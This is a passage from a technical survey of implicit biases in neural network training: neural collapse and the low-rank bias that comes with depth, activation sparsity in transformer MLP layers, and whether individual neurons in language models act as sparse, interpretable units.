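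2. After subtracting the overall mean, the class means have nearly equal lengths and form nearly equal angles, as wide as possible.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class points the same way as that class's mean.
4. The classifier chooses the class whose mean is nearest.

They proved that the last two properties follow from the first two if the final classifier is the best one for its representations, as measured by squared error or margin. All the models were trained with weight decay, so these experiments alone cannot separate the effect of implicit bias from that of an explicit penalty.

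### Three classes in a plane

Suppose three classes have centred means of length one, and every pair of means has cosine c. Centred means add up to zero, and the squared length of their sum is 3 + 6c, so c must be −1/2. The means are therefore 120 degrees apart in a plane, for example at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

For K classes, the same calculation gives K + K(K − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1). The means span K − 1 dimensions and are spread equally across them. Ten class means span nine dimensions, with cosines of −0.11 between them. This is a low rank for a layer with hundreds of neurons, but it is the highest rank ten centred points can have.

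A test of collapse has to check that the individual cosines between class means agree. Their average is not evidence of collapse, as Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*. Centring alone makes the average −1/(K − 1) whenever the means have equal lengths. For example, the corners of a square, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), have an average cosine of −1/3, just like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, but the square's individual cosines are −1 for opposite corners and 0 for neighbouring ones. Papyan and colleagues checked the individual cosines and found that their spread fell toward zero.

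### Representations as free variables

Most explanations of collapse use the unconstrained features model. It leaves out everything below the last layer and treats each training example's representation as a vector of free variables, optimised together with the classifier's weights, usually with weight decay on both. The justification is that an overparameterized network could map each training example to almost any representation.

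Let H hold the representations and W the classifier's weights, so that Z = WH holds the score of every class for every example. By the identity for weight decay on two factors, the smallest penalty for a given Z is proportional to its nuclear norm. If the layer has at least K neurons and all classes have equally many examples, collapse then follows from symmetry:

1. Swapping two examples of a class, or renaming the classes, changes neither the total loss nor the nuclear norm.
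2. Both quantities are convex, meaning that the value at an average of several matrices is never above the average of their values. Averaging a best Z over all swaps and renamings therefore gives another best Z. In it, each example has one score for its correct class and another score shared by all wrong classes.
3. Adding the same number to all scores leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged, and the nuclear norm is smallest when each example's scores add up to zero. The columns of Z then form the equal-angle arrangement.
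4. The factors W and H with the smallest penalty have this arrangement too.

The model's solution is symmetric because it depends only on the labels. The labels don't encode that cats look more like dogs than like trucks, so the solution cannot represent this resemblance.

### More layers favour lower rank

The deep unconstrained features model puts several weight matrices after the free representations. Researchers use it to study deep neural collapse, in which the same pattern appears in several of the last layers. As in deep matrix factorization, weight decay on N factors penalises the sum of σ²ᐟᴺ over the singular values σ of their product. For N above two, this penalty is not convex, so the averaging argument fails and a lower-rank solution can have a lower regularised loss.

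Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) proved in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* that collapse is then often not the best solution. They used squared error and ReLU layers without bias terms. In this setting, collapsed class means are at right angles, so ten classes need ten dimensions. Collapse is optimal with two weight matrices or with two classes, but not with three matrices and at least ten classes, or with four or more matrices and at least six classes.

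For ten classes, their alternative assigns each class one of the ten possible pairs of five letters. The middle layers represent class AB by the sum of a direction for A and a direction for B, and likewise for the other classes, so these layers have rank five. Before the last ReLU, one neuron weights A and B by −1 and the other letters by +1. Up to scale, its value is −2 for class AB, 0 for AC and 2 for CD, and the ReLU keeps only the 2. Ten such neurons, one per pair, raise the rank back to ten, which lets the classifier tell all the classes apart.

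This solution is dictionary-like, since each class is the sum of two of five directions and each direction appears in four classes. But the model doesn't include the pictures, so any assignment of pairs of directions to classes gives the same loss, and two classes can share a direction without having anything else in common.

In experiments with four weight matrices and ten classes, gradient descent reached a lower loss than collapse allows, with ranks of five to eight in the middle layers. Some runs found exactly the solution with pairs. Súkeník and colleagues then trained an ordinary image classifier with five extra layers at the end. The third of these layers had a rank of eight or nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and five to seven on handwritten digits. The weight decay was 0.08 and 0.04, much stronger than the 0.0005 that Papyan and colleagues used on the same datasets.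 With weak weight decay or very wide layers, training often ended in full collapse, despite its higher loss.

Variation *within* classes disappeared in every experiment. Súkeník and colleagues proved that this within-class collapse remains optimal in the last layer at any depth. This makes sense because merging a class into one point also lowers the rank.

### Cross-entropy and the number of directions

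Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the result to cross-entropy. For linear layers, they used a simpler alternative that groups the classes in pairs. An example scores 1 for its own class, −1 for the other class in its pair, and 0 for the rest. With ten classes, the matrix of scores has rank five.

An even more extreme alternative places the classes around a circle. A unit vector's dot product with itself is always larger than with any other unit vector, so two dimensions are enough to classify any number of classes. The margins are small, though, so the scores have to be much larger to reach the same margin as the other solutions. The table compares the sums of σ²ᐟᴺ for ten classes when each solution has a margin of one. N is one more than the number of weight matrices because the free representations are also a factor in the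 product.

| Weight matrices | Collapse, rank 9 | Pairs, rank 5 | Circle, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

Collapse minimizes the penalty only when there is a single weight matrix. Garrod and Keating proved that as layers are added, all but at most two of the best solution's singular values shrink at least exponentially relative to the size of the output, provided weight decay weakens fast enough with depth. They also proved, under a technical assumption, that collapse is not optimal in sufficiently deep ReLU models.

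### Why training still finds collapse

Gradient descent can settle at a collapsed solution even when another solution has lower loss. Garrod and Keating showed that, under weak weight decay, the loss has no downward curvature in any direction at some collapsed solutions, so gradient descent can easily get stuck there. They also found that, as the layers get wider, the set of weights that produces collapse grows faster in dimension than the sets that produce lower-rank solutions. With ten classes, the ratio of dimensions between collapse and the solution that arranges classes in pairs approaches 9 to 5. Garrod and Keating call this explanation for why training reaches collapse heuristic, and a higher-dimensional set of weights does not guarantee that training ends in it.

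Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) removed weight decay in *The Implicit Bias of Depth: From Neural Collapse to Softmax Codes*. As in other linear networks, gradient flow on cross-entropy still favours a small sum of squared weights for a given margin. The penalties in the table therefore also apply here, and the low-rank bias comes from depth alone. Collapse remains a local optimum of this margin problem.

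The early part of training determines which candidate solution the network reaches. With one weight matrix, smaller singular values catch up with larger ones, but with more matrices, the larger ones pull ahead while all of them are small, as in deep matrix factorization. In a very wide network with random initial weights, however, training initially changes the scores almost equally in all K − 1 directions. The singular values then stay nearly equal until they are large enough for collapse to be stable.

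The experiments agreed with this account. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis added ReLU layers to the end of an image classifier and found that the effective rank of its class-averaged scores fell with more layers and generally rose with wider ones. Lower rank tended to go with worse predictions on new images.

Residual connections may favour collapse too. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that the best solutions for residual networks and transformers with normalisation layers come closer to collapse as depth grows. In the limit, normalisation fixes the length of each representation and weight decay affects only the last matrix, so there is no long product of matrices to favour low rank. The theorem does not show that training reaches the best solutions. It also assumes balanced classes and identical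 labels for identical inputs, and the transformer version requires a width of more than twice the vocabulary size.

### What happens in language models

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each possible next token. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) was the first paper to measure collapse in such models, using models with up to 205 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. None of the usual conditions for collapse applied. The vocabulary of 29,233 tokens was far larger than the representations' 64 to 1,024 dimensions, token frequencies were very unequal, and training stopped long before the loss reached zero. Different tokens could also follow the same context. More than half of the training sequences began with "Once upon a time", and only about three quarters of those continued with a comma.

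Larger models still moved partway toward collapse. As size increased, the representations of contexts with the same next token clustered more tightly relative to the distances between the tokens' means, and those means spread more evenly over the sphere. But the cosines between means became less equal, and the classifier's weight vectors did not align with the means. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their data, how evenly the means were spread accounted for 49% of the variation in loss on new text, and the relative spread within tokens accounted for 19%.

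Wu and Papyan's measure of within-token spread depends on the length of the vectors. Doubling every vector would cut the measure to a quarter without changing the geometry, and they report that the token means grew longer in wider and longer-trained models. Part of the apparent collapse could therefore come from longer vectors. Abrahao found that the same kind of measure had created a false trend with model size in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*.

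Abrahao analysed representations near the output of 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, measuring variance as a share of the total so that the scale of the representations did not matter. In 13 of the models, 79–91% of the variance was between contexts with the *same* next token. The share was 69% in GPT-2 XL, and it would be zero under full collapse. Larger models were not consistently closer to collapse.

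Some of this variation is unavoidable. Suppose the next token is either "he" or "she", and the context determines how likely each is. A linear readout gives identical vectors identical probabilities, so the representations of these contexts have to differ. Abrahao proved that their average squared distance from their mean is at least

16 q̄(1 − q̄) · I / R².

Here q̄ is the average probability of "he", I is the information that the context gives about the choice, and R is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two tokens' readout vectors. If "he" has probability 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the rest, q̄ is 0.5, I is 0.37, and the bound is 1.47/R². The true minimum in this example is 4.83/R², so the bound is loose. "He" sometimes follows a context that favours "she", so even the contexts followed by "he" cannot all share one representation. Abrahao proves the bound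 only for two tokens and conjectures a version for more.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out what replaces collapse when the same context recurs with different continuations. In the unconstrained features model, as weight decay goes to zero, the dominant part of a context's representation depends only on which tokens ever follow it, and a smaller part at right angles to the first encodes how often each token does. Representations of contexts with the same set of possible next tokens come to point in the same direction, and those of contexts with overlapping sets point in similar directions. A four-layer transformer with a 104-token vocabulary matched these predictions when trained until its loss was almost as low as the data allowed.

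In their approximation, a context's representation is roughly the sum of one direction for each token that can follow. These directions are reusable parts, but they correspond to possible next tokens and don't show how the model recognised the context.

### Labels or reusable parts?

Fully collapsed representations trivially meet the definition of dictionary-like features, because each class has one direction and each input belongs to one class. A sparse autoencoder could recover these directions perfectly, but they would give no information beyond the model's own predictions. The set of directions can also have any orientation, so collapse gives no reason to expect single neurons to match classes.

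Collapse can even erase more useful features, as Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) demonstrated in *Structure Before Collapse*. They trained small transformers on inputs that combined one of two colours with one of four shapes. Each of the eight combinations had its own label, so nothing in the labels related a red circle to a red square. A representation built from reusable parts would add a colour direction to a shape direction. If these six directions are orthogonal and equally long, the centred class means have the following cosines:

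| Pair of classes | Colour plus shape | Full collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle and red square | 0.2 | −0.14 |
| Red circle and blue circle | 0.2 | −0.14 |
| Red circle and blue square | −0.6 | −0.14 |

Early in training, the representations grouped by colour and shape, in some models almost exactly as they would if each were the sum of a colour part and a shape part. After thousands of passes over the same 800 examples, they moved toward being equally far apart, as in neural collapse. The largest models came closest to both patterns, so a lack of space did not cause the early grouping. Two more complex artificial languages gave similar results, although the final collapse was less complete.

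A simpler model without attention suggests where the early structure comes from. It represents an input by adding up a trained vector for each token and rescaling the sum to length one. When training changes the vector for a token such as "dark red", the representation of every input containing that token changes too. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis proved that, under certain conditions, the first gradient step favours grouping by shared attributes. In this model, the reusable features come from structure in the inputs and from weights shared between inputs, both of which the unconstrained features model leaves out.

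More complete collapse also does not imply more useful features. In the experiments of Papyan and colleagues, accuracy on new images rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points after the models had fitted the training data, but it fell by 2.7 points for one network on ImageNet. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found several settings in which more collapse on the training data was associated with worse performance on new data and new tasks.

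Language models usually see most of their data only once, so they may never reach the late phase in which the artificial languages lost their structure. In Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, Abrahao found that differences between ten broad categories of tokens made up 15–21% of the variance within the first thousand steps. The categories then faded, as they had in the artificial languages, and their share fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. But it later rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes.

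Most of this evidence comes from layers close to the output. According to *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024), researchers have also observed within-class collapse in intermediate layers of classifiers. But in the small transformers that Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis studied, the geometry of the labels was generally strongest near the output, and grouping by attributes could remain visible in earlier and middle layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer might therefore find reusable features even in a model whose last layer has collapsed.

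## Why are so few neurons active in a transformer's MLP layers?

In many trained transformers, only a small share of an MLP layer's neurons are active on any one token. No term in the loss rewards this sparsity, so it looks like an implicit bias. Unlike neural collapse, this sparsity occurs at every depth of the network and concerns individual neurons.

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) studied this activation sparsity systematically in models including T5-Base, which learns to fill in missing stretches of text and has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. The neurons use ReLU, which outputs exactly zero unless its input, the pre-activation, is positive, so active neurons can be counted without choosing a cut-off. With random initial weights, a neuron is active about 50% of the time. By the end of training, an average of 2.7% of neurons were active, or about 83 per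 layer, with a range of 1.1% to 12.0% across layers. In ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the average was 6.3%.

Different tokens activate different neurons. Li and colleagues recorded the first layer of a trained T5 model at 409,600 token positions. Every neuron was active at least occasionally, but about 93.5% were active at fewer than 10% of the positions. The layer therefore cannot be replaced with a small, dense one.

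Larger models were sparser. In a T5 model with 32 encoder layers, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active. Widening the layers also lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised their number.

### Sparsity with nothing to learn

One might suppose that neurons are rarely active because each detects something rare, such as a particular topic. Li and colleagues tested whether sparsity needs structure in the data by training image transformers on data without it:

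| Training data | What the model can learn | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures with random labels | Which label belongs to which picture, by memorising | Below 10% in every layer |
| Random pixels in place of the pictures | The same | Below 10% in every layer |
| Random pixels and random labels, never repeated | Nothing that helps with the next example | Nearly 10% to 20% in the middle layers, fewer in the first four |

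The data did affect the result, since the middle layers were clearly denser in the last test than in ordinary training. But the shares of active neurons were all far below the initial 50%.

Because random pixels contain no concepts for neurons to detect, these results mean that sparse activity in a language model is not evidence that its neurons have learned concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, whose quality metrics were broadly similar for random and trained transformers. Neurons trained on real text may still detect concepts, and the next section covers what they respond to.

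Sparsity can appear even when there is nothing to learn. When Li and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on an endless supply of random images and labels, the share of active neurons fell close to zero. This may be because the best prediction is then the same for every input, so any neuron that responds to only some inputs adds error. With a fixed set of random images, the share was highest when the network was just wide enough to fit them, and lower for both narrower and wider networks.

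### Why active neurons get pushed down

The first explanation starts with the gradient at initialization. Suppose a network's output f is the sum of each neuron's activation aᵢ times its output weights vᵢ, and the loss is half the squared distance to a target y. For an active neuron j, the slope of the loss with respect to its pre-activation is

(f − y)·vⱼ = aⱼ|vⱼ|² + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) − y·vⱼ,

where the sum covers all the other neurons. Random output weights are independent of each other and of the target, with an average of zero, so the last two terms average to zero. The first term is always positive, and gradient descent therefore lowers active neurons on average.

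For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, the target is 3, and the other neurons contribute nothing. If the output weight is 0.5, the output is 1 and the slope of the loss is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1, so training raises the activation. If the output weight is −0.5, the output is −1 and the slope is (−1 − 3) × (−0.5) = 2, so training lowers the activation twice as fast. The average slope is 0.5, so training lowers the activation on average. This happens because a randomly connected neuron adds noise to the output, and lowering its activation removes some of that noise.

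ReLU makes the effect hard to reverse because once a neuron is inactive on an example, that example no longer changes the neuron's weights. The tanh function, which ranges from −1 to 1, has no such inactive region. For tanh, the same calculation gives a push toward zero from both directions, and Li and colleagues found no sparsity when they trained the language model BERT with it.

Li and colleagues proved their result for squared error and cross-entropy, but only for the last hidden layer and the first training step. *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) extended it to every hidden layer of a ReLU network, using an approximation for cross-entropy. In deeper networks, the terms that involve pairs of neurons average to zero or more instead of exactly zero, so the push is still in the same direction.

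They call the consequence negative weight drift, and describe it as a loop:

1. The slope for a weight is the slope for the neuron's pre-activation times the incoming activation. Incoming activations are never negative after a ReLU, so the average weight falls.
2. Lower weights on non-negative inputs give lower pre-activations, and more neurons become inactive.
3. As the loss falls, the gradients shrink and the drift slows down, but the weights keep their negative offset.

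In experiments, most of the drift happened in the first iterations. The weights of a five-layer network trained on random inputs and targets also drifted, except in the first layer. The theory predicts this exception because the raw inputs were negative as often as positive.

In GPT-nano, a language model with 124 million parameters, 89.0% of the neurons were inactive on average, compared with about 71% in a plain multilayer perceptron, 80% in an image transformer, and only 44% in a convolutional network. Shvetsov and colleagues attribute the convolutional network's lower share to batch normalization, which subtracts the mean just before the ReLU. However, when Li and colleagues removed batch normalization from a similar network, sparsity hardly changed in most layers, though they had to lower the step size and alter the residual connections to train it. Most open language models released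 since 2023 use RMSNorm, which rescales activations without subtracting their mean, so it would not counteract the drift.

### How much sparsity can a network tolerate?

Shvetsov and colleagues also forced networks to particular levels of sparsity, either by keeping only the largest activations or by shifting the pre-activations. They fitted a curve to 79 combinations of model and sparsity level. If s is the share of zeros, performance relative to the best result for each architecture is about

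0.978 − 0.635 · s¹⁶·⁷².

On average, performance falls by 0.2 percentage points at 70% sparsity, 11 points at 90% and 27 points at 95%. But architectures differed a lot, and the sparsity level explained only 57% of the variation in performance. A plain multilayer perceptron did no better than chance at 95% sparsity, while GPT-nano's loss stayed nearly flat up to about 91%. The often-quoted limit of 70% is therefore an average across architectures, and GPT-nano's natural sparsity of 89% is within the range it tolerates.

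The flat part of the curve is also relevant to whether this sparsity is an implicit bias. At the first step, turning neurons down lowers the loss. But if networks with 30% and 70% zeros can perform equally well, the loss alone does not determine where between them training ends.

### Flat minima

The drift theorems apply only at initialization. In *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation that would hold throughout training. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and researchers widely believe that gradient noise drives training away from sharp minima.

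The connection to sparsity comes from the gradient for an MLP layer's first weight matrix. Let x be the layer's input for a single token, and gᵢ the slope of the loss with respect to the activation of neuron i. The gradient for that neuron's input weights is gᵢx if the neuron is active and zero if it is not. The squared length of the whole matrix's gradient is therefore |x|² times the sum of gᵢ² over the active neurons. Averaging over the training data and rearranging gives

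average number of active neurons = (mean squared gradient) / (mean of |x|²gᵢ² over active neurons).

With cross-entropy, the mean squared gradient equals the sum of two curvature terms, one for the loss and one for the predicted probability of the correct answer. Peng and colleagues call this sum augmented flatness, although a lower value means a flatter landscape.

The equality holds at any depth and at any point in training, provided that the neurons use ReLU, the loss is cross-entropy, and no pre-activation is exactly zero. For inputs with multiple tokens, the numerator is defined for a hypothetical network with a separate copy of the MLP weights for each token.

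The equality would also hold for a network with random weights, so it cannot explain by itself why training makes activations sparse. If the mean squared gradient is 2 and each active neuron contributes 0.02, then 100 neurons are active. If the mean squared gradient rises to 3 and the contribution per active neuron rises to 0.06, only 50 are active, even though the landscape is less flat by this measure.

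Peng and colleagues observed the same pattern in image transformers. Both quantities rose during training, and activations became sparser because the denominator rose faster, not because the curvature term fell. Why the slopes at active neurons grow so much is still an open question, and they have no theory for it. Late in training on ImageNet, activations became somewhat denser again.

They then changed the models in ways that should lower the ratio. They set a minimum scale for the layer's inputs, added separate trainable biases for each token position, and replaced ReLU with a function that gets steeper as its input grows. In an image transformer, the share of active neurons on test data fell from 8.7% to 5.5%, and accuracy dropped by 0.6 percentage points. In T5-Base, the share fell from 29.9% to 18.0%, and the loss improved. Because they made all three changes together, these results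 only weakly support any single part of the theory. The unmodified T5-Base also had about 11 times the share of active neurons that Li and colleagues had measured, so sparsity can differ greatly between training runs of the same architecture.

Peng and colleagues designed activation functions with a flat stretch on which the output is constant but not zero, and used them in an image transformer. In most of the deeper layers, at least 70% of the pre-activations ended up on the flat stretch, wherever it was. If training favoured small outputs, they would have gathered where the function crosses zero. Most outputs were therefore nonzero, but small changes to the input did not affect them. With ReLU, we cannot tell whether training favours zero outputs or insensitivity to small changes, because the output on ReLU's flat stretch is zero.

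### Large steps and noise

The third explanation builds on diagonal linear networks, where gradient noise brings training closer to the L1 solution. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues conjecture in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) that something similar happens in deep networks.

When the step size is large, the loss often levels off because the weights bounce between the sides of a valley. Gradient noise grows with the loss, so it stays strong during this phase. Its effect on each weight is also proportional to how strongly that weight influences the output. In a two-layer ReLU network, a neuron's weights influence the output only on examples that activate the neuron. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that noise therefore shrinks this influence wherever fitting the data does not require it, leaving each neuron active on as few training examples as possible, but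 they have no proof for networks of this kind.

To test the idea, they trained DenseNets, a type of convolutional image classifier, without weight decay or any other explicit regulariser. They measured the share of distinct active neurons, treating neurons with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. Near the end of the network, the share was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones. The share was lower when they trained with large steps for longer.

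This is close to the test proposed in the first section, since only the training schedule changed. However, the count can be low because few neurons are active or because few are distinct, and we don't know how much each contributed. Also, in similar networks trained with small steps, the early and middle layers stayed close to their random starting values, so part of the difference may come from lazy versus rich training in general.

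In a diagonal linear network, full gradient descent, which has no sampling noise, generally missed the sparsest solution even with large steps. The effect of noise on language models is less certain. Vyas and colleagues found no lasting benefit from noise in a single pass over the data, but they did not measure sparsity.

Noise in the inputs can also produce sparsity. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, trained networks with one hidden layer to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones. Suppose the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to a neuron's pre-activation. If the pre-activation would otherwise be 0, the ReLU keeps only the upward changes, and the average output is 0.40. If it would otherwise be −2, the average output is only 0.008. A neuron whose pre-activation is usually far below zero therefore passes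 on little noise.

Bricken and colleagues showed that the noise effectively adds three terms to the loss. These terms lower the loss when neurons are inactive, when they stay far from the threshold, and when their input weights specialise in different features. Trained networks developed negative biases and sparse activity, and no neuron was inactive on every input. On raw image pixels, many neurons also learned patterns like those that neurons in the visual system respond to. So pressure toward sparse activity can produce specialised neurons when the data have structure, even if that pressure has nothing to do with concepts. But Bricken and colleagues added this noise deliberately, and ordinary language model training adds no equivalent noise to the input.

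### Models without exact zeros

Most current language models use gated MLP layers. Each neuron in these layers multiplies two numbers, one of which has passed through a smooth function such as SiLU or GELU. These functions turn strongly negative inputs into small numbers, but almost never into exact zeros. For example, SiLU turns −3 into −0.14.

Most pre-activations seem to be negative in ungated models with smooth activation functions, as they are with ReLU. In GPT-nano with GELU, Shvetsov and colleagues found that 89.3% of pre-activations were negative, almost the same as with ReLU. They also replaced GELU with ReLU in three other trained networks and trained each for one more pass over the data. Between 58% and 74% of activations were then exactly zero, close to the share of negative pre-activations before the change. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

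In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured sparsity in gated models by how many activations can be set to zero with little loss of performance. They keep just enough of the largest activations to make up a fraction p of the total absolute value, and set the rest to zero. If a vector is (6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and p is 0.9, only the 6 and the 3 remain, for a sparsity of 60%. Critical sparsity is the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original performance.

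Szatkowski and colleagues measured it in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to tens of billions of parameters. It tended to rise with model size and was generally highest for the neurons' final outputs, after the two numbers are multiplied. For LLaDA-8B, which writes text by filling in many positions at once over several steps, it averaged 68.1% for these outputs and 56.8% when they cut the layer's inputs as well. Both averages were well above those for a Llama model of the same size. It also varied by task. For the neurons' outputs in LLaDA-8B, it ranged from 50.8% on a pronoun resolution test to 83.3% on a test of everyday physical knowledge.

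Critical sparsity is not directly comparable to a count of exact zeros. Even in a vector of random Gaussian numbers, the smallest 60% of the entries make up only 30% of the total absolute size, so removing them might barely affect a model's performance even though the vector is not sparse. Szatkowski and colleagues also found that in most models, the inputs to MLP layers, which do not come directly from an activation function, could be cut about as much as the gates. A critical sparsity of 50% may therefore reflect redundancy rather than a few neurons producing most of the layer's output.

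Many large models also divide each MLP layer into experts and use only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts, so 93.75% of a layer's neurons are idle by design. The selected experts still tolerated about as much sparsity as ordinary MLP layers. Most of the total sparsity in such a model comes from the architecture and is not evidence of implicit bias.

Exact zeros have returned in models that use squared ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero and squares positive ones. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that 92.73% of the activations in Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA language model with 8 billion parameters, were zero. The share varied little across 256 batches of text, and the densest batch had 91.76% zeros. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training. The two models differ in architecture and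 training as well as size, so size may not be why the larger one was sparser.

### Which explanation fits best?

| Explanation | Depth | Late training | Smooth functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative weight drift | Proved for every hidden layer | Proved only at initialization, though the offset persists in experiments | Observed but not proved |
| Flat minima | Holds at any depth | Holds throughout, but the change in the ratio is unexplained | Does not help, because almost every neuron has a nonzero slope |
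| Gradient noise | Proved for diagonal linear networks, conjectured for deep ones | Acts as long as the steps and the loss stay large | Untested in these experiments |

Negative drift is the best-supported account of how sparsity begins. It explains why sparsity develops even with random data, why tanh prevents it, and why the share of active neurons falls so early. It does not explain why the pre-activations in Peng and colleagues' experiment gathered on flat stretches of the activation function away from zero. Noise could explain that result, because random changes to a neuron's input weights do not affect its output when it is on a flat stretch.

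Some evidence fits both accounts. Li and colleagues found that larger step sizes gave sparser activations in two-layer networks, as the noise theory predicts. But Shvetsov and colleagues found that larger steps also cause more drift.

A better test would be to train copies of one ReLU transformer to the same loss, changing one factor at a time. Using larger batches with the same step size in some copies would reduce gradient noise without changing the average push on active neurons, so the noise theory predicts denser activations and the drift theory predicts little change. Other copies could train without the average downward push for the first few thousand steps. If they later became just as sparse, drift would not be necessary for sparsity. The flatness equality would hold in every copy, so it could not be used to distinguish the two theories, but it would show whether the curvature or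 the slopes at active neurons had changed. Repeating the runs on random data would show whether the same cause produces sparsity when there is nothing to learn.

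## Are individual neurons the sparse units of language models?

A neuron that fires on 2% of tokens could still respond to a dozen unrelated things, so activation sparsity alone doesn't make neurons readable. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated meanings, and monosemantic if it has one. For several years, most researchers assumed that neurons in language models were mainly polysemantic, but work from 2026 has reopened the question.

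### Why researchers turned to dictionaries

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to match clean features. Experiments with small artificial networks suggested a reason, since neurons went from representing one feature each to several as features became rarer in the data. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and many researchers moved to sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give two other reasons for the move. Representations appeared to change from layer to layer, and recalling a single fact appeared to involve many neurons.

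Some of the evidence for neurons with multiple meanings is weaker than it looks. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations for each class of text in a dataset. For positive and negative IMDB film reviews, the two selections shared more than 60% of their neurons, while random selections would share about 30%. But positive and negative reviews use mostly the same language, so a neuron that responds to actors' names would rank highly for both without having two meanings.

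### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that accounts for one behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs, kept the top k and set all the others to their average activations. They checked how much of the difference remained on new sentences.

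Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of MLP layers, whose coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own. Using the neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's effect, which treats the nonlinearities as fixed multipliers for each input, closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders. With this estimate, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons preserved almost the whole difference between singular and plural, and setting those 200 to their averages removed almost all of it.

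The other neurons still contributed in this test, because their average activations carried everything the sentences had in common. So 200 neurons are enough to choose between "is" and "are", but not to produce the whole prediction.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a strong effect and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. Single neurons can therefore have clear roles, but because the 23 were hand-picked, they are little evidence of how readable the other 234 are.

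Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons without choosing tasks in advance. They recorded which neurons in the same model most influenced the next token on each of ten million prompts, then grouped neurons that often appeared together. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". The table shows how much the predictions changed on random prompts ending in "an", measured by KL divergence, which is zero when they don't change.

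| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six in the group | 4.99 |
| All except four that are important on most kinds of text | 3.15 |
| All except those four and the six in the group | 0.053 |

These layers have 86,016 neurons, so the result is striking for this one task, but it is much less typical of language as a whole. On ten million new prompts, groups of up to 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer in only 10.3% of cases, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues think that some of the remaining predictions may need many neurons, and that their search may have missed some groups.

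### Dictionaries that rediscover neurons

In a gated MLP layer, each neuron's activation is SiLU(g) · u, where g and u are two weighted sums of the layer's input. When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is about

gu = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)².

The neuron's activation is large and positive when g + u is large, and large and negative when g − u is large. Each sign therefore corresponds to a different input direction, and researchers often treat the two signs, or poles, as separate units.

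Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared these units with transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Many transcoder features had nearly the same input and output directions as a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, such features made up 5.9% of the dictionary for the 1B model and 37.1% for the 27B model. They fired so often that they accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all feature activations, respectively. They were much less common in early layers.

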